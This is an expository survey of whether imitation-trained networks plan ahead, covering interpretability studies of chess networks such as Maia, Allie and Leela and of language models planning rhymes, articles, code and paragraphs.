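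The paths in the training data were already perfect, so these remedies only bring a network up to the level of its demonstrator. But they make it harder to argue that predicting the next token rules out learning to plan. To find out whether a network that copies moves has learned to look ahead, researchers have to examine its internals, and chess is the clearest place to do so.

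## Do game-playing networks look further ahead than the players they imitate?

Chess engines look ahead by tree search. A program tries possible moves, then the replies, then the answers to those replies, and judges the positions it reaches. Engines built around a neural network often use a version called Monte Carlo tree search. The network supplies a policy and a value, which is an estimate of who will win, and the search program uses them to look ahead.

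Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, describe the usual procedure. The program goes down one path of the tree at a time. At each position s, it follows the move a with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\tau(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

Here Q is the average value the search has found so far for positions after the move, τ is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets how much weight the search gives the policy. When the path reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. When the search ends, each move's probability is its share of the tries.

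Suppose the policy gives a capture a probability of 0.9 and a rook sacrifice 0.1. Let c be 2, let values run from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and let untried moves have a value of 0. Each try of the capture returns 0.1, while each try of the sacrifice returns 0.8, because the search finds that it wins. The program tries the capture ten times before the sacrifice's score overtakes the capture's, 0.63 to 0.62. After 50 tries, about two thirds have gone to the sacrifice, so the program now prefers a move that the policy rated unlikely.

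A network can also choose a move in one pass, without a search program to try moves out. It receives the position, processes it through a fixed number of layers and outputs move probabilities. If such a network looks ahead, it must do so by latent planning in its activations.

### Clones of human players

Maia is a family of nine chess networks that are trained only to imitate people and choose each move in one forward pass. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained each network to predict the moves of Lichess players in a different 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Each network predicts best for players rated near its own band.

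They also tried a more obvious model of a human player, the engine Stockfish, in 15 versions with different limits on search depth. The strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, even though they play far better than those people. If Vera were simply a strong player who stops searching after three steps, a version that stops at about the same depth should predict her best. Maia predicted human moves much better than any version of Stockfish. Stockfish also evaluates positions differently from people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search depth. Still, it suggests that a person is not well described as an engine with a depth limit, so there may be no single limit for a network that learns from people to learn or to drop.

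Jacob and colleagues report that the weakest Maia networks seem to outplay the people they imitate when they sample at low temperature, much like the chess transformers that exceeded their players' ratings. But networks trained on stronger players improve by much less than the players do. The strongest network, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, plays hundreds of points below them even at low temperature, except in bullet chess, where players have very little time to plan and rely more on intuition. In Go, pure imitators of top experts had also reached only a middling expert level.

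The exception for bullet chess suggests that the clones lack some of their demonstrators' planning. To see what planning would add, Jacob and colleagues gave three of the Maia networks a search of 50 tries per move, using each network's own policy and value. They did the same for a Go network they had trained on about 73,000 professional games. The table shows how often each version's first choice matched the human's move.

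| Players predicted | Network alone | With search, best setting of c | With search, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Search also made the networks much stronger. With some settings, the network with search won more than 90% of its games against the network alone, and it still predicted people's moves better.

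Adding search made the clones stronger and also better at predicting their players' moves. The gain in prediction is better evidence about planning, because almost any engine would beat these clones, and a stronger engine needn't play more like a person. If a clone already took account of everything its players foresaw, adding search should have made its predictions worse. Predictions improved most for the strongest chess players, so strong players seem to choose moves partly because of consequences that their clones don't work out.

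However, search could improve a clone's predictions even if the clone looked as far ahead as the players, because it also averages the network's value estimates over many positions, which helps if those estimates are noisy. For players rated 1100, the gain of 0.2 points is barely larger than the sampling error, so it gives little reason to think that their clone looks less far ahead than they do.

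### What a gain of 0.2 points can show

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces a better clone, called Allie. It is a transformer with 355 million parameters that started from the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and was then trained on 91 million human games by supervised prediction, without reward training. It uses both players' ratings and all the moves so far to predict the next move, how long the player will think about it and who will win.

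On 884,049 test positions, Allie's first choice matched the human's move 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for Maia. Adding a search that averaged 50 tries per move raised the figure only to 55.9%, a net gain of about 1,800 positions.

The small gain from search doesn't show that Allie already finds whatever the search finds. The gain would also be small if few positions required looking ahead, or if the search corrected some predictions and ruined others. For example, it might correct 2.1% of them by finding what the player saw and ruin 1.9% by finding what the player missed. The gain is also an average across players, and the benefit of search appeared at ratings of 2300 and above. And no predictor can match every move of players who don't always choose the same move in the same position. Even a perfect copy of Vera would match her only 70% of the time in the position where she sometimes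 captures the knight and sometimes retreats.

The effect was much larger in games against people on Lichess. Each version of Allie below imitated a player with its opponent's rating, except the one in the second row, which always imitated a player rated 2500.

| Version of Allie | Performance against players rated 1100 | Performance against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples a move, no search | 1134 | 2136 |
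| Plays the most probable move, no search | 1799 | 2260 |
| 50 tries for every move | 1180 | 2318 |
| More tries where people think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

Against the strongest opponents, the best form of search added 392 rating points. A player with a lead that large should score about 90%. Search barely changed how often the network's moves matched human moves, but it turned a player that lost nearly every game at this level into a competitive one. This is possible because a single blunder can lose a game, and one move is only a few percent of the moves in a game. How often a network matches human moves is therefore a poor measure of how well it plans.

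The table also shows the effect of consistency separately from that of planning. Always playing the most probable move leaves out scattered mistakes, but this version of Allie still performed 240 points below the players it was imitating. It was still imitating players rated 2500 when it faced opponents rated 1100, so playing much better than those opponents doesn't mean it outperformed its demonstrators.

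When Allie samples its moves without search, it plays about as well as weak players but much worse than strong ones. It may look less far ahead than strong players do, or it may have worse judgment. The papers on Maia, on search with cloned policies and on Allie report no tests of whether the networks represent future moves internally, so their evidence comes only from the networks' predictions and play.

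A clone might also have information about consequences that it doesn't use. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, trained a network to predict both the moves of players at any rating and the results of their games. The move it predicts often isn't the one with the best predicted result. In simulated games, they replaced a few of the predicted moves with those the network's own value output rated best, and results improved. In many settings, these moves helped more than Stockfish's did, because the simulated player could follow them up more easily.

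The same difference separated Vera's exact copy from a planner who used her win rates. However, this clone didn't learn only from people, because it started from the weights of Leela Chess Zero, a network that had learned from a search program.

### Leela's demonstrator is a planner

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that normally combines a network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied its policy network without the search. A slightly smaller version of that network, choosing each move in a single pass, has reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

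They explain that the network learned by supervised training on the search results of an earlier model. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the details. An engine plays games against itself and searches before every move. In each position, the policy network then learns to predict how the search divided its tries among the moves, by minimizing

$$-\sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_b N(s,b)}\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

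This is the behavioral cloning loss, except that the target is the share of the search's tries that went to each move instead of a recorded move. In the earlier example, the old policy gave the sacrifice a probability of 0.1, but two thirds of the tries went to it. The new network therefore learns to give the sacrifice a probability of about 0.67 in one pass, whereas the old network needed a search of 50 tries to reach that figure.

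So Leela's policy network imitates a planner. Reward also shapes it indirectly, because the value estimates that guide the search come from training on who won earlier games. The box-pushing network, which has an internal plan, learned directly from reward. If Leela has learned to look ahead, this shows that a network can learn to do so by copying the results of a search, but not that it would learn to do so by copying Vera.

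### Finding future moves in the activations

Leela is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the board's 64 squares. This makes its activations unusually easy to interpret, because researchers can look for a future move on the square where the piece would land.

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so Leela makes the first and third moves and its opponent makes the second. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela plays the knight move because it leads to this checkmate, the activations on h4 should affect that choice before any piece has moved.

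To test this, they made a small change to the board in each puzzle, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the winning move but hardly affected the output of a much weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered board. Doing this for the third move's square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares with no special role, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

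A second line of evidence concerns how this information reaches the first move. Transformers pass information between positions through attention heads, and one head in layer 12 often carries this information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues blocked only that connection by setting one number out of about 1.5 million to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the researchers blocked these heads from computing what the piece could do after the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they used for this test.

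A probe trained to predict the third move from Leela's activations was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of Leela. The interventions are still stronger evidence that Leela uses this information.

These results apply only to a narrow selection of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500, or 2.5%. They kept only puzzles in which the weaker network gave none of the winning side's moves a probability above 10% and Leela gave each of them at least 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, because otherwise there would be no single third move to predict.

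This selection is a sensible way to find look-ahead if it exists, but it doesn't show how often Leela uses it. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were much weaker in the other puzzles, so they may partly reflect a mechanism for handling sacrifices.

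Three turns is also a modest distance to look ahead. It is as far as Vera looks in the earlier examples, and many people can do it. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela compares different lines of play, as a search program would.

### Seven moves and two possible plans

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used similar methods to look for Leela's moves at the fifth and seventh steps, counting both players' moves. Looking ahead to the seventh step involves three more moves by Leela and three replies. The probes were less accurate for more distant moves. Their accuracy for the seventh was low, though still higher than on an untrained network, and Cruz suggests that Leela cannot look much further ahead than this.

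The head in layer 12 also carries information back from later moves. It responds to certain patterns of squares, such as a move to one square, a capture on that square, and then a move elsewhere, whether the pattern covers moves one to three or three to five. This is some evidence for a general method, because a network that had memorized a separate trick for each distance would be less likely to reuse the same head.

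Cruz also found signs that Leela considers alternatives. In 609 puzzles with two good first moves, Leela gave each move about half of its probability. When Cruz disturbed the square of the third move in one line, Leela often became more likely to start the other line. We would expect this if each first move's probability depended on where that move leads.

Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network could learn that a certain arrangement of pieces makes both a sacrifice and a later rook move likely, without calculating that the sacrifice makes the rook move possible. The interventions make this explanation less plausible, but they don't show what steps Leela would use to do the calculation.

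### A checkmate that the last layers discard

A network may compute a good plan but not follow it. Sandmann and colleagues investigated this by checking which move Leela would play if its computation stopped after each layer. They switched off the contributions of all later layers and let the final part of the network turn the remaining activations into move probabilities.

In many puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. One of these puzzles has a forced checkmate in two moves that starts with the queen capturing on f1. Every other move leaves the player losing by the equivalent of more than four pawns. The following figures come from the late-2026 revision of the paper, which numbers the layers from 0 to 14.

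| Stage | Queen takes on f1 (wins) | Queen takes on h2 | Queen retreats to c8 | Queen retreats to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| After layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| After layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| After layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| After layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| After layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
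| Final output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

The winning move's high probability after layer 0 probably doesn't reflect planning, because the early layers favor captures in general, including the losing capture on h2. The change at layer 12 is stronger evidence of planning, because the winning capture rises to 88.3% while the losing one falls to 3.3%. Layer 12 also contains the head that carries information back from the third move. When Sandmann and colleagues blocked that one connection, the winning move's final probability dropped from 5.8% to 1.0%, so even the original 5.8% depended on looking ahead.

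The last two layers then replace the capture with quiet queen moves, and the policy output gives the capture a probability of only 5.8%. Leela's value output, however, gives the player a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture.

Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles of this kind, using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and Leela's final choice is a quiet move in 68.3%. Probes could still predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved.

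They attribute the failures to a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they changed the activations after layer 13 so that the output put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 that it had missed before and miss 129 that it had solved. The test supports their explanation, though they measured safety with formulas from an old version of Stockfish, which may not match anything Leela represents.

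In a tournament between versions of Leela that stopped at different layers, the full network finished about 600 rating points above the version that stopped after layer 13. The last layer therefore improves play in most positions but makes it worse in some unusual ones, so the preference isn't simply a defect.

So a network that plans far ahead internally may not act on its plan. A researcher who found the checkmate in Leela's activations would wrongly predict that Leela plays it. Someone who saw only Leela's move might wrongly conclude that it can't look two moves ahead, even though a small change to its activations would make it follow the plan.

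### Comparing the horizons

None of these studies found a learner that looks further ahead than its demonstrator, but none measured how far ahead both look in the same positions. The papers on human clones don't report how far ahead the players looked, and the papers on Leela don't report how deep the search went in the training games, so the comparison has to rely on indirect evidence.

| Learner | Demonstrator | Evidence about the two horizons |
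|---|---|---|
| Maia, upper bands | Players rated up to 1999 | Learner's is probably shorter, since search improves both its play and its predictions |
| Maia, lowest band | Players rated 1100 to 1199 | Unclear, since search hardly improves its predictions |
| Go network | Professionals | Learner's is probably shorter, for the same reasons as in Maia's upper bands |
| Allie | Players of all levels | Learner's is probably shorter than that of strong players |
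| Leela's policy network | Tree search with an earlier network | Learner reaches up to seven moves but misses solutions that the search finds |

Leela's row is based on a direct comparison of the moves that the network and its demonstrator chose, though not of how far ahead each one looked. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training procedure on the puzzles that its policy network gets wrong. The search spent an average of 93.1% of its tries on the correct move and ranked that move first in 99.4% of the puzzles. These positions most likely never occurred in training, but if they had, the demonstrator would have provided the right answer. So on these puzzles the imitator planned less effectively than its demonstrator.

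Leela's network can still look further ahead than the earlier network did without search. Suppose a network that looks three moves ahead guides a search that looks six ahead, and a new network learns to look five ahead by copying that search. If the new network then guides another search, that search may look eight moves ahead, giving the next network a better demonstrator. Repeating this can extend the horizon for many generations, even though no network ever looks further ahead than the search it imitates. The extra foresight comes from the searches, which pure imitation of human games doesn't include.

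Weak human players remain the most promising demonstrators for finding an imitator that looks further ahead than they do. A network might learn some look-ahead from the many players who see a short tactic coming, then apply it in positions where those players usually fail. Researchers could test this with Lichess puzzles, which are rated by how people do on them. They could choose puzzles that players rated 1100 almost never solve because the benefit arrives on the fifth move. They could then check whether the Maia network for that band gives the solution more probability than its players do, and whether disturbing the fifth move's square takes that probability away. A low-temperature vote among the players could explain a high solving rate, but not why a square that matters only four moves later affects the choice.

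## Do language models plan ahead of the word they are writing?

In chess, researchers could look for a future move on the square where the piece would land. Text has no equivalent of these squares, so studies of language models mostly use rhymes, where an earlier word restricts a later one. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

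A writer could improvise such a line, starting the line with hunger and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or plan it by choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that leads to it. Both methods could produce the same couplet, so the researchers examined the model's internals.

The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The intervention changed the middle of the line as well as its last word, because "like a starving" wouldn't lead naturally to "habit".

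The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the next line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" changed the ending from a peaceful night to a green meadow. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may improvise its rhymes in the other poems, or the method may have missed some features.

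Haiku had further training after pretraining, so its planning may not come from imitation. Outsiders also can't inspect its activations. Several groups have since looked for the same mechanism in open models, including base models.

### Two conditions for a plan

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen define latent planning by two effects that a representation of a later word must have:

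- *Forward planning:* the representation causes the model to write that word, at least two tokens later.
- *Backward planning:* the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

The "rabbit" features in Haiku meet both conditions. A model writing the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" might meet only the first. It may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the word in between would be "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation did not help choose the word leading up to "Austin".

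This counts as planning in the same sense as in chess because it meets the second condition. The present move is the word "like", and the future outcome is a line that can end in "rabbit".

Many earlier studies only trained probes to predict later words from a model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one such experiment to see what the probes had found. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. A probe trained on the activations at the last token of the request could often predict which animal the model would choose. For Llama-3-8B, the probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, was between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer.

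They then copied all the activations on that token from one story into another. If these activations had determined the animal, the second story should have switched to the first story's animal. This happened less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, and in most cases the animal didn't change. The sentences gave little sign of backward planning either. One introduced "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

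The probe may have detected something correlated with the choice, such as a story's setting. Or the model may store its choice in several places, so that changing it in one place isn't enough. Either way, the probe's success didn't show that the model had a plan at that point.

### One word ahead

Choosing between "a" and "an" is a very small planning problem, because the choice depends on a word the writer hasn't written yet. Hanna and Ameisen gave models 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". About 77% of the answers needed "a", so a model could do quite well by always writing "a". Recall on "an", the share of cases needing "an" in which the model wrote it, is therefore more informative than overall accuracy.

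The tests used instruction-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family. Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model to follow requests. It usually includes imitation of good answers, and developers often add reinforcement learning. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". Recall rose with size and passed 80% at 14 billion parameters.

The smaller models often failed even when they could work out the upcoming word. In a similar task, the prompt describes some cats leaving, and the model has to continue "Now, there" with "is 1" or "are 2". Small models could work out the number, but they didn't use it in time to choose the verb, so they produced sentences like "there are 1 dog".

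In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they strengthened features for writing "an". Switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. In cases a model had gotten wrong, strengthening the "accountant" features fivefold made "an" much more likely. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so those models seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism.

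The "accountant" features promote "an" mostly through intermediate steps. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened these features again while holding all the model's other features fixed, the effect became much weaker. The simpler explanation, that the features directly promote "an" because the two words often occur together, therefore can't account for most of the effect.

Base models can plan ahead too. On the article task, the base versions with at least 1.7 billion parameters had slightly better recall on "an" than the instruction-tuned ones. On the verb task, only the instruction-tuned versions became good at choosing "is", although the base models could also get the right number. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article task resembles ordinary text, while the verb task involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasizes.

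They traced the mechanism only in the instruction-tuned models, so the only evidence for base models is that they choose the right article. A base model could have learned that descriptions of financial work go with "an", but it would need many such associations to do well across hundreds of descriptions. Looking one word ahead is a simpler explanation. Looking ahead this far also takes no more foresight than the people who wrote the training text had, since they had to choose each article before writing its noun.

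The ability to plan ahead doesn't seem to be general. On a Spanish version of the task, where the model chooses between "el" and "la" before a noun, recall on "la" never passed 60%, and features for the coming noun were often missing. A model may learn to look ahead separately for each pattern that is common enough in its training data.

### Does the rhyme shape the line?

Writing a rhyming couplet gives a model more words in which to plan how a line will end. To test whether models do this, Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but its activations at the start of the second line seemed to contain little information about how that line would end. Later, features that detect the approaching end of a line directed the model's attention back to the first line, from which it retrieved the sound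 to match.

At the end of the first line, the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme sound and strengthened those for another. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features do affect a later word. To test whether the models also wrote a different line to suit the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, then had the model finish each while still pushing it toward the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after both, so the altered lines did not prepare for it any better. The researchers conclude that the models planned forward, by representing a rhyme in advance, but mostly did not plan backward, by choosing earlier words to lead to it.

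Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler intervention. They averaged a model's activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with "pain", did the same for lines that rhyme with "sick", and used the difference to push the model from one sound to the other. In general, to move from category C₁ to C₂, they added to the activations

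$$s = 1.5\,\left(\bar{x}_{C_2} - \bar{x}_{C_1}\right)$$

where each x̄ is the average activation for that category, at one layer and one token. They tried this on 23 models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base models. In nearly all of them, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without the intervention.

The intervention could also change the words leading up to the rhyme. Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the intervention pushed it toward words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

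To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues gave the model only the second line of each couplet, without its last word, and had it fill in the word. Without the first line, nothing indicated that this was a poem. If the model had chosen the line's earlier words to suit the rhyme, it should still pick a word with the right sound more often than chance. All the models did, about as often for lines written under the intervention as for lines written without it.

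This test is probably more sensitive than the one on the Qwen-3 models. In that test, the first line and the push toward the new rhyme stayed in place, and together they strongly favored that rhyme whatever words came in the middle of the line. Small preparations in those words would then make little difference.

But the more sensitive test can also pick up very short plans. A model that writes "in the" because it is about to write "night" will pass, even if it had not represented any rhyme three words earlier. Hanna and Ameisen found this kind of preparation in their larger models. When they strengthened a feature for "night" in ordinary prose, a sentence about a girl who saw a cat changed to say that she saw it in the night. Even in the largest model, only about 10% of such attempts produced a coherent sentence that included the word and had adapted to fit it.

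In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect in four couplets to two attention heads that carry information from the end of the first line. These heads usually affected word choice only toward the end of the second line. The two studies' findings are therefore more similar than their conclusions. Both found that the rhyme shapes the last few words, and neither provides much evidence that it usually shapes the whole line.

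### Where the rhyme is stored

Changing a model's activations on the word "fright" to resemble those for "fear" is a lot like changing the word in the prompt. Even a model that doesn't plan ahead, and only uses the first line when it needs a rhyme, would then rhyme with "fear". A changed rhyme is therefore weak evidence that the model had chosen one in advance. The line break is a better place to intervene because it has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from earlier text.

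Nicole Ma and Nick Rui compared the two positions in *Where's the Plan?*, using 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, particularly in the larger models. Ordinary correlations between nearby words don't fully explain this, because in general text probes did no better than word frequencies at predicting a token eight places ahead, the average distance from the line break to the rhyme.

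They then replaced activations with those from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing one layer's activations at the line break redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of runs. The 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts. In the other 13 models, even replacing every layer's activations at the line break redirected at most 7% of rhymes. Replacing the activations on the rhyme word itself worked well in most of those models, for example in 75% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B.

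Most of these models encode information about the rhyme at the line break but don't use it from that position. They seem to retrieve it from the earlier rhyme word when they generate the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the position that determines the rhyme shifts from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30, and Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the largest Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B and doesn't show the shift.

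Ma and Rui counted only whether the final rhyme changed, so their result concerns forward planning. Maar and colleagues found that interventions at the line break worked well in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, and that the words before the new rhyme also led up to it. These two models are the best evidence that a network trained only to predict text can learn to plan a rhyme as Haiku does.

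The smaller Gemma-2-2B apparently doesn't plan the rhyme in the carrot couplet. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the instruction-tuned version the same first line, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for a feature that represented a specific later word. Suppressing the feature had to remove that word, change the next token and change at least one token in between. No feature met all these criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write the word, and before that the model had only features for sounds and for the theme of compulsion.

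The studies thus demanded different things before they called a rhyme planned:

| Study | Evidence required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | The altered line makes the new rhyme likelier, with the first line still present | Little backward planning in Qwen-3 models |
| Maar and colleagues | The line leads to the rhyme even without the first line | Some planning in all 23 models |
| Ma and Rui | Activations at the line break control the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B among 14 models |
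| Nainani and colleagues | A feature for one specific word controls it and the words before it | None in Gemma-2-2B, on one couplet |

A model that represents only a sound in advance, and doesn't select the word until late, could pass the second test and fail the last. It would still be planning ahead, though its plan would be rather vague.

### Planning in code before and after instruction tuning

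Nainani and colleagues applied the same criteria to 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B had solved. They classified 13 solutions as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the rest.

In one of the planned solutions, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. The correct instruction contains a "1" that selects this element, since programmers count from zero. A feature for that "1" was already active eight tokens earlier, when the model wrote a comma. The comma makes sense only if something follows it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

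The base model solved all 11 tasks in the improvised group but only 7 of the 13 in the planned group. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, all six would have landed in the planned group only about 1.3% of the time. But tasks that call for planning may be harder. The researchers also chose only tasks that the instruction-tuned model could solve, so its perfect score was guaranteed.

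Two of the base model's failures are more informative. One task asked for a formula containing n + 2. The base model had features for the correct "2", but also for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula, and it wrote the wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct one. Another task required sorting a list of digits, but the model planned toward the word "max" instead. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice among plans but doesn't create the ability to plan.

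This fits the rhyme results, in which base models generally rhymed less reliably than their instruction-tuned versions but responded to the same interventions. Pretraining seems to be enough for planning over short distances. But base models plan less reliably, which makes them less goal-directed on most measures, even if they plan just as far ahead.

### Preparing for later words

Next-token training might seem to give a model no reason to think about any token after the next one. This is a mistake, because the loss is a sum over all the tokens in a text. A transformer can reuse what it computed for earlier tokens, so useless work on the present token may lower the loss on a later one. In 2024, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, wrote the training signal, or gradient, as

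$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_{i}\;\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

where ℓ_j is the loss on the prediction made at position j, and θ_i stands for the network's parameters as it uses them at position i. Terms with j = i train each position for its own prediction. Terms with j > i train it to compute things that will help later.

Wu and colleagues called this kind of preparation *pre-caching*. They contrasted it with *breadcrumbs*, where a model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help later as well. To distinguish the two, they deleted the terms with j > i during training. A network trained this way, which they called myopic, can still read its earlier computations, but training doesn't reward it for preparing anything for later use.

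Pre-caching was clearly useful on an artificial task. The network received a series of numbers and sometimes had to output the sum of the sines of the previous ten. The best approach is to compute each sine when its number arrives, before it is needed. In one version of the task, an ordinary network reached a loss of 0.003, while a myopic one stayed at 1.03. A network that always answers zero has a loss of 1.26.

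Natural language gave a different result. They trained GPT-2's 124-million-parameter architecture from scratch on short passages, purely by next-token prediction:

| Training | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic network gave the correct token about 11% less probability on average than the ordinary network did, so pre-caching helps a little. But with breadcrumbs alone, it still got 94% of the ordinary network's benefit from earlier text. Pre-caching became more important in larger models from the Pythia family, with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

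But a network can prepare information for later without planning backward. One that computes a sine early doesn't choose a different output because of it. During pretraining, as in the star-shaped graphs, the network receives the text's actual next token regardless of what it predicted. Training therefore can't reward the word "like" for making "rabbit" easier to reach. It rewards predicting "like" only if the writer used that word, perhaps because they had "rabbit" in mind.

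Pretraining thus encourages a model to look ahead only as far as this helps it predict what authors wrote. Hanna and Ameisen add that a model that fails to predict "an" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so it gets only one token wrong. They suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs may face more pressure to plan, because they have to continue from their own mistakes.

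### Whole paragraphs

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for longer plans in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. They tried to reconstruct a paragraph from the model's activations at the paragraph break just before it. One method copied the activations into an otherwise blank prompt and let the same model continue. The other trained a linear map from the activations to a numerical summary of the coming paragraph, which a separate program turned back into text.

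They scored each reconstruction by its similarity to the paragraph the model actually wrote. For comparison, they also gave the model a blank prompt plus the first few tokens of that paragraph:

| Source of the reconstruction | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens revealed | 0.50 |
| Linear map from the activations | 0.55 |
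| Whole earlier text, continued again | 0.82 |

The activations at the break were therefore about as informative as the first five tokens. They contained the subject more reliably than the details. With the linear map, 76% of reconstructions were at least in a related general domain, but only 3% shared details with some supporting facts. The same approach worked less well for an outline of the entire answer.

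In another experiment, Gemma-2-9B wrote one paragraph on a topic such as blockchain and then one on an unrelated topic such as Mayan architecture. Text reconstructed from just before the break had an average similarity of only 0.12 to the second topic, compared with 0.48 at the break itself. The model apparently had little information about the second topic until it had to start writing about it.

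Most of this evidence comes from decoding, so it has the same weakness as the animal probes. A model needs a paragraph's topic to choose the paragraph's first word, so breadcrumbs are enough to explain the results. The request may also have specified the topic. Backward planning would require the end of one paragraph to prepare for the next, which these experiments don't test.

How far ahead a language model's activations contain information about later tokens seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that in text generated from grammar rules, activations contained steadily less information about tokens further ahead. It also reports that when networks had to find a path, their early activations contained much more information about later steps. *Before the Choice* says related work found traces of correct continuations that the models didn't use.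 A planner would need to represent such alternatives to compare them.

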